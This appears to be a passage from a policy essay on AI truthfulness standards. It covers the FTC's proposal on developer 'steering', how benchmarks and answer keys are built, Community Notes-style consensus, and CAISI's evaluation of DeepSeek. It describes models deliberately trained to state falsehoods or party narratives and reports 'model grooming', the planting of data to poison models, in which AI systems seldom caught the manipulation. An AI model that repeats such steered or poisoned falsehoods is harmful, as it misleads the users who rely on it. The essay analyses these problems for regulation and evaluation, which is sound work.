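The three groups compare the proposal to a hypothetical policy for newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers claim to report the truth and that readers rely on that claim. Any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim would then have to change its editing or carry a permanent disclaimer that the agency approves. Most people would call this censorship, and the groups see no reason to treat AI models differently. They rely partly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court treated social-media companies' choices about which posts to display as protected expression.

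The FTC would probably reply that it targets misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect, and not the editorial judgements behind a model. This reply works if a company makes a specific promise and breaks it. For example, a newspaper that advertised its restaurant reviews as independent while secretly taking money from restaurants for good ones could hardly claim that consumer law was censoring it. The reply is much weaker when the promise is only implied and the FTC has to decide which political emphasis counts as the "best output", because the FTC is then judging the speech itself.

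The three groups also warn that a future commission could use the same power against a model's answers about climate science or vaccine safety. The risk exists under the current government too. A developer that trained its model to follow the large studies on vaccines and autism instead of the CDC's revised page would deliberately depart from an official source. A commission that accepted the CDC's position could call this steering, even though the training made the model more accurate.

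### The case for supporting the proposal

Hidden steering is a real risk that users are badly placed to detect. An accidental error may disappear when someone asks again, but a falsehood the developer trained into the model can appear in every answer. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that market forces discipline companies whose systems repeatedly give false answers, but customers can punish a company only for errors they notice.

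The conservative group America First Legal urged the FTC to adopt the policy "in full", according to CyberScoop. The group argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have programmed their models to present liberal values as neutral, and that a reasonable consumer would not expect this from the advertising. Americans of both parties perceive a left-leaning slant in most models' answers, which supports part of this argument. But Fulay and colleagues found that a slant can arise without anyone intending it, and the FTC's theory requires a deliberate choice.

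The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a foreign-policy think tank, calls the proposal "an important step" but thinks it overlooks foreign governments. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) describes *model grooming*, in which a government floods the web with material for language models to learn from or retrieve. FDD's own research found too much state-aligned media in American models' answers about international conflicts. FDD also cites an experiment in which researchers planted misleading data, and AI systems reached false conclusions in about half of 450 trials and detected the manipulation in only 6%.

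FDD wants companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on sources controlled by a hostile state. It compares this to the FTC's requirement that people who endorse a product disclose hidden connections to the seller. The idea is attractive because an official has to establish only where the information came from, not whether it is true. It should work reasonably well when a chatbot retrieves a web page, but tracing an answer to particular documents in the training data is much harder. Foreign influence also falls outside the FTC's account of steering unless the developer chose it. Leah Siskind, a fellow at FDD, told CyberScoop that the US proposal was "not addressing that at all" and seemed more concerned with a power struggle with the states.

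### Two test cases

Suppose a company advertises a chatbot to schools as historically accurate. The company believes that the Nobel committee unfairly overlooked many other women in physics, so it secretly trains the chatbot to say that twelve women had won the Nobel Prize in Physics by the end of 2025, when five had.

The FTC's theory fits this case well. The company made a specific promise, the prize committee's records show that the answer is false, and the training instructions show that the error was deliberate. The false answer would matter to a school choosing a chatbot. Nobody needs to find an unaltered model or decide what the best possible answer would be. The case would be just as clear if a developer with the opposite politics had trained the model to answer "two". If the company had sold the chatbot as an alternative-history game, it would not have deceived anyone, because players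 would expect invented facts.

Suppose the same company tells its model to mention slavery whenever someone asks for a short biography of Thomas Jefferson. The model accurately says that Jefferson wrote most of the Declaration of Independence, served two terms as president and enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime. One user thinks the last fact distracts from Jefferson's achievements, while another thinks a biography without it would be misleading.

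The FTC could treat the instruction as steering, because the developer had a moral reason for it and did not disclose it. The developer could reply that the instruction makes the biography more complete. A rival that told its model to leave slavery out could similarly say that a short biography should concentrate on public office. Comparing the two models' output would not help, since neither biography contains a false statement and they differ only in what they include. Free Press claims that the FTC could punish a company whose model included information about slavery. This probably exaggerates the agency's intent, since the FTC's own example concerns distorted facts, but the phrase "worse output" does not rule out such a case.

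If the company in the Jefferson case had advertised, more specifically, that it never gives its model instructions about particular historical figures, the FTC could show that the claim was false by comparing it with the model's instructions. The FTC would not have to decide how a biography of Jefferson should read.

Elon Musk's interventions in Grok are a real case between the two. CyberScoop reports that Musk has publicly admitted intervening when Grok's answers upset him, and that this has shaped its answers on subjects such as race relations in South Africa. The FTC's proposal cites an advertisement for Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" but doesn't mention the interventions. An investigator would have to separate changes that made Grok's answers false from changes in emphasis, and find out whether Musk meant to correct errors or to promote a view. Musk's public posts might count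 as disclosure, but the FTC's standard requires a disclosure that users are likely to see, and many Grok users will never have read the posts.

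## Keeping the definition narrow

A narrow standard of truthfulness would apply to claims that anyone can check, such as how many women had won the Nobel Prize in Physics by the end of 2025. It would leave to other tests any question whose answer can't be looked up, such as how much of a short biography of Thomas Jefferson should be about slavery. Evaluators and regulators would need rules to keep the standard that narrow, and each rule has a drawback.

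### Admitting a question

The basic rule for evaluators is to include a question only if people have agreed in advance on a method for settling it. OpenAI applied part of this rule when it required every SimpleQA question to have a single, indisputable answer. Evans and colleagues count a question as settled if the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly agree, even if doing so takes years of training. The rule excludes the question of how a minimum wage affects jobs, because economists disagree about which comparisons to trust, but it allows a question about what the Congressional Budget Office estimated that effect to be in 2019, because anyone can read the estimate.

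Evaluators who choose their method after testing can pick the one that gives the result they want. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, found that forcing models to answer political questions with yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, committed to its benchmarks before evaluating the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.

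An agreed method can still be wrong, as it was when doctors prescribed leeches. Evans and colleagues therefore want evaluators to treat many verdicts as provisional and keep rechecking them. If a supposed falsehood turns out to be true, the evaluators could reverse the penalty. A model could also express any view if it did so tentatively. For example, it could say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. This leaves room for unpopular ideas that may prove right, but a skilful system could still mislead people with hedged claims.

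### Agreement across political lines

If the people who choose the questions share a political outlook, their agreement proves little. Community Notes, the system that X uses to attach corrections to posts, offers a possible remedy. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's notes for helpfulness, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree both rate it well. In simplified form, the algorithm predicts each rating as

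rating = μ + *a* + *b* + *f* × *g*,

where μ is the average rating, *a* is the rater's general generosity and *b* is the note's general helpfulness. The algorithm places raters (*f*) and notes (*g*) on a scale that it infers from past ratings, so *f* × *g* absorbs support that comes from one side. X shows the note if *b* is high enough.

Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. The first note appeals to 90% of the left and 10% of the right, and the second to 60% of each. The first would win a simple vote, with 74% support overall against 60% for the second. But if the two sides sit at +1 and −1 on the scale, support for the first note is 0.5 plus or minus 0.4, depending on the side, while support for the second is 0.6 on both sides. The second note therefore has the higher *b*, 0.6 compared with 0.5.

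The notes that X shows seem to be mostly accurate. Matthew Allen and colleagues checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines for a 2024 paper in the medical journal *JAMA* and judged about 97% of them accurate. But many accurate notes are not shown to everyone. Later that year, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. X did not show an accurate note to all users on 209 of them.

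Losing good questions does less harm to a benchmark than losing good corrections does to a social network, because a benchmark needs only a sample. But the losses would fall more heavily on facts that embarrass one side. Suppose six people from each side vote on every question, and each has a 5% chance of rejecting a sound one. If the vote must be unanimous, only 54% of sound questions survive. If four votes from each side are enough, more than 99% do. But if 60% of one side rejects a fact because it embarrasses their party, that fact survives less than a fifth of the time, even under the four-vote rule.

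The panel should therefore vote on the method before anyone looks up the answer. Democrats and Republicans who disagree about a president's economic record may still agree to take the unemployment rate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Voting first reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a panel member who can guess the answer may still vote tactically.

### Sources, scores and appeals

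An answer key should give the source and date of each answer, which rules out answers that rest only on an evaluator's word. Readers could then see whether an answer about vaccines changed because of new studies or because the CDC rewrote a web page. But developers can train models on a published key, so an evaluator can publish the method, the scoring rules and some of the questions immediately, and the rest after retiring the test.

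Accuracy, even-handedness, calibration and abstention each need a separate score. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu measured refusals and errors separately for nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese model BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions in Chinese, but only about 8% of its responses were completely inaccurate. DeepSeek refused about 36%, and about 22% of its responses were completely inaccurate. A single censorship score could rank either model as worse, depending on how it weighted refusals and errors. Even with separate scores, though, a company could advertise only its best one.

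Finally, developers should be able to challenge the answer key. Evans and colleagues would let the AI system and the people responsible for it present evidence for a disputed statement, and they want evaluators to publish as much of the exchange as possible. Such appeals would help correct errors like those the physicists found in their own solutions for TheoPhysEval.

Appeals can also bias a score, because developers have no reason to challenge marks in their favour. Suppose the key to a 1,000-question test has 30 wrong answers. A model answers 20 of those questions correctly but is marked wrong, and on the other 10 it gives the same wrong answer as the key and is marked right. If its initial score is 900, successful appeals raise it to 920, although the correct score is 910. The evaluator should therefore also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right.

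### Rules for regulators

A regulator can avoid ruling on vaccines or wages by holding companies to their own claims. The FTC has long required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. In 2024 the Texas attorney general took a similar approach to Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate, and in a settlement the company agreed to explain how it calculated any such figures it advertised.

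To support a claim that fewer than one in 100,000 outputs contain a severe error, a company would need to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. In general, if it finds none in *n* outputs, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

This approach doesn't cover vague boasts, so a company can escape it by promising nothing specific. Disclosure partly fills this gap. Both the federal purchasing order and the FTC's proposal let companies pursue other aims if they disclose them, and a regulator could ask for the instructions and training aims that affect factual answers. But users may never read a disclosure, and an instruction to state falsehoods makes the model less truthful even if the company discloses it.

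Regulators should punish only knowing falsification, such as secretly training a school's chatbot to say that twelve women had won the physics prize. They should not punish a conclusion merely because officials dislike it. Honest mistakes should also be exempt, just as the FTC's proposal exempts errors caused by technical limits.

This rule lets careless companies off and gives them a reason not to investigate their models' errors. Evans and colleagues proposed the negligent falsehood standard partly to avoid having to prove intent. That standard suits an evaluator's score better than a fine, because a mistaken verdict only takes a few points off a score. A regulator could still treat an error as knowing if someone reported it with proof and the company failed to take reasonable steps to correct it.

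### Who judges the judges

Evans and colleagues propose two kinds of organization to apply a truthfulness standard. Certification bodies would test a system before release and approve it only if it met the standard. Adjudication bodies would examine statements people reported after release. The two complement each other because certifiers can ask far more questions than any user, while complaints come from real conversations the certifiers may not have anticipated.

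Most checks would have to be cheap. Anyone might run free software on a doubtful statement, and only the hardest cases would go to a panel of experts or a jury of randomly chosen people with time to study the issue. If the software reliably predicted the verdicts of these slower investigations, people could trust its results without paying for one each time.

Users also need to know that their chatbot is the one that passed. Evans and colleagues suggest auditing companies occasionally and withdrawing certification from any that deployed a different system. Evaluators must also understand a topic at least as well as the system they judge. In 2021 Evans and colleagues thought that groups of human experts could outperform AI on almost all questions, but TheoPhysEval suggests this is no longer safe to assume.

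They fear political capture of the bodies that evaluate AI truthfulness, and also that one official notion of truth could become entrenched by accident. Their safeguards include penalising only egregious falsehoods, not tying evaluators closely to precedent, and keeping rules for AI from restricting human speech. These would limit the damage a captured body could do, but a government that controlled the body might abolish the safeguards.

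Capture would be less dangerous if several evaluators competed and developers could choose whether to take part. If one evaluator changed its answer on vaccines under political pressure, the others could keep theirs, and anyone could compare the answer keys. But developers would favour lenient evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them and could shop around for a better rating. Evaluators might also divide along party lines, with each side trusting only its own.

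A better arrangement would let buyers, not developers, choose the evaluator. Evaluators can also test any publicly available model without the developer's permission, so a developer could not avoid scrutiny by refusing a certificate.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek is a useful test of these rules because a government agency scored models partly on their political content. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, many of which tested skills such as programming. The evaluation included 190 free-response questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

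NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives DeepSeek V3.1's rate as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the US models. If each of the 190 answers counted once, the difference in English would be small, with V3.1 echoing a narrative in about ten answers and the US models in four to six. The difference in Chinese would be much clearer, at about 23 answers compared with four to six.

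The measure is broader than truthfulness. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, about another Chinese model, defines the "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of party talking points that a model aligns with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, on a larger set of questions than DeepSeek's. The definition doesn't require a talking point to be false. A model that said China had lifted nearly 800 million people out of extreme poverty would be repeating a favourite claim of the party, which the World Bank also makes. The phrase "inaccurate and misleading" is an improvement, but a misleading statement can still be true.

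CAISI used private benchmarks for part of the evaluation. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objects that outsiders cannot reproduce or verify these benchmarks. Hartford makes uncensored AI models, so is hardly neutral, but publishing sources and dates would answer this objection.

An earlier US government test gives an idea of the subjects involved. According to Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025), the State and Commerce Departments found Chinese models more likely to support Beijing's territorial claims in the South China Sea. DeepSeek's model also repeatedly used language about "stability and social harmony" when asked about Tiananmen Square. Under the rule for admitting questions, some questions on such subjects would pass and others would not:

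| Question | What could settle it | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Did Chinese troops kill civilians in Beijing in June 1989? | Witnesses, photographs and hospital and diplomatic records | Yes, and the answer is that they did |
| Exactly how many people did they kill? | No complete count exists | No, though a model can report the range of estimates |
| Was the crackdown justified by the need for stability? | Nothing, without agreement on values | No |
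| Did a tribunal reject China's claim to historic rights in the South China Sea in 2016? | The text of the ruling | Yes, and the answer is that it did |
| Do the Spratly Islands in that sea belong to China? | Nothing that the rival claimants accept | No |
| Does the government in Beijing administer Taiwan? | Who collects taxes, runs the courts and commands the army there | Yes, and the answer is that it does not |
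| Is Taiwan part of China? | Nothing, until people agree on what the question means | No |

Pan and Xu's marking rule also fits the narrow standard fairly well. They counted a response as completely inaccurate only if it failed to convey the key parts of the correct answer. For example, a response about Gao Yu had to state that she is a journalist who was arrested. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist, which is false by any reasonable method of checking.

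Hartford also objects that CAISI did not test US models for US bias. This limits what the comparison shows about bias in general, though a false statement about Tiananmen is still false. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) partly addresses the problem by pairing 32 questions about subjects sensitive in China with Western parallels, such as Tiananmen with Kent State, where the Ohio National Guard shot and killed four students in 1970. On 29 of the pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the Chinese question but not the Western one. The paired events differ greatly, so the pairs test for unequal treatment rather than truth.

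*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far a model's answers differ from those of other models, which requires no answer key. DeepSeek-R1's answers stood out on 100 questions about China but not on 100 about US politics. However, most of the comparison models were Western, and an unusual answer is not necessarily false.

Evaluators could also compare a model's answers to the same factual question in different languages. If the model says in English that troops killed civilians and in Chinese that they did not, at least one answer is false. This check would use the gap between DeepSeek's results in the two languages, but it would miss falsehoods that the model repeats in both.

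None of these tests establishes why a model repeats an official narrative. Fortune (2026) describes a *Nature* paper that found signs that Claude and GPT models had been trained on Chinese propaganda. The models could reproduce some of the propaganda's distinctive phrases. Ozerov found that most of the models tested, including American ones, were more favourable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove that Chinese regulation caused the censorship they measured. A regulator who wanted to punish knowing falsification would therefore need evidence of the developer's intent.

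CAISI's results are good evidence that DeepSeek's models repeated more party narratives than the US models did, especially in Chinese. They are much weaker evidence about how many false statements the models made. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". His remark is a good reason to want a second evaluator, although it does not show that anyone distorted the scores.

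### The case against a narrow standard

A narrow definition has serious drawbacks. The first is that evaluators who penalise only falsehoods can give high scores to skilful propaganda, which often works by leaving things out. In the DeepSeek case, Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about internet censorship. It avoided mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and stressed that the government manages the internet lawfully.

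Evaluators can check for some omissions by listing the facts an answer must contain, as Pan and Xu did for Gao Yu, or by asking a direct follow-up question, such as whether China blocks foreign news sites. These methods only cover facts that somebody thought to include, and they can miss slant in tone or emphasis. A truthfulness score should therefore never be taken as proof that a model is free of propaganda.

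A narrow standard could also reward people for disputing settled facts. If evaluators drop every question that causes an argument, a government or a party can keep a falsehood from being tested by repeating it loudly, and the test would lose the facts that most need defending. The CDC's page on vaccines and autism shows that such disputes can come from an official source as well as from a fringe group.

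Evaluators should therefore require anyone who objects to a question to identify a fault in the method, and then apply the same objection to comparable questions. The CDC's objection to the vaccine studies, for example, would rule out calling any medicine safe. Unless the objector accepts that result, the question should stay. A captured body could still rule badly on the objection, but it would have to explain publicly why vaccines deserved a stricter standard than other medicines.

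The most far-reaching complaint is that a narrow definition may keep only the questions that matter least. Few people need to know when a Colombian municipality was founded, but many want advice about how to vote, what to believe about a war or whether a policy is fair. A model could score 99% on the admissible questions and still mislead millions of people on the others. Calling that model truthful would make the problem worse, because users would also trust its untested answers.

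This complaint is right about the label. Evaluators should call a score for accuracy on medical facts exactly that, and not present it as a verdict on the whole model. But checkable questions include drug doses, weight limits and the terms of a contract, where a wrong answer can kill or ruin somebody. They also bear on political disputes, since a false unemployment figure can distort an argument about a president's record. A broader truthfulness score would not help settle the questions that can't be checked, and would only make the evaluator's own judgement look like a measurement.

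### Five claims

The rules can be combined into a short procedure for a doubtful claim:

1. Split the claim into parts and specify what any disputed words mean.
2. Ask whether people of differing politics would accept a method for settling each part before they knew the result. If not, leave that part out of the truthfulness score and consider testing for even-handedness instead.
3. Apply the method and record the source and date. If the result is a range, check that the model reports the range and does not overstate its certainty.
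4. Before punishing a company, ask whether it made a specific promise that it could not support, or knowingly made its model state a falsehood.

Applied to five claims, the procedure gives these results:

| Claim | Evaluator's verdict | What a regulator could do |
|---|---|---|
| "Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist" | False, according to the Nobel Prize's records | Act if the developer knowingly trained the model to say so |
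| "Vaccines cause autism" | False, according to large studies, whatever the CDC's page says | Act on knowing falsification, but never punish a model for contradicting the CDC |
| "A federal minimum wage of $15 would have cost 1.3 million jobs" | Overconfident, though true as a report of the budget office's central estimate | Nothing |
| "DeepSeek's models are propaganda tools" | Evaluators can check how often the models repeat specified falsehoods, but "propaganda tools" needs a definition and evidence of purpose | Nothing, unless a company knowingly falsified its model's answers |
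| "Our chatbot makes a severe error in fewer than one answer in 100,000" | Unsupported until the company defines "severe" and produces a large enough test | Demand the evidence, and act if the company had no reasonable basis for the claim |

The vaccine claim is the most likely to go wrong at the second step. A panel that voted on the claim itself might split along party lines. If an evaluator instead asked the panel how to find out whether a medicine causes a disease, both sides would probably agree on comparing large numbers of people who took it with similar people who did not.
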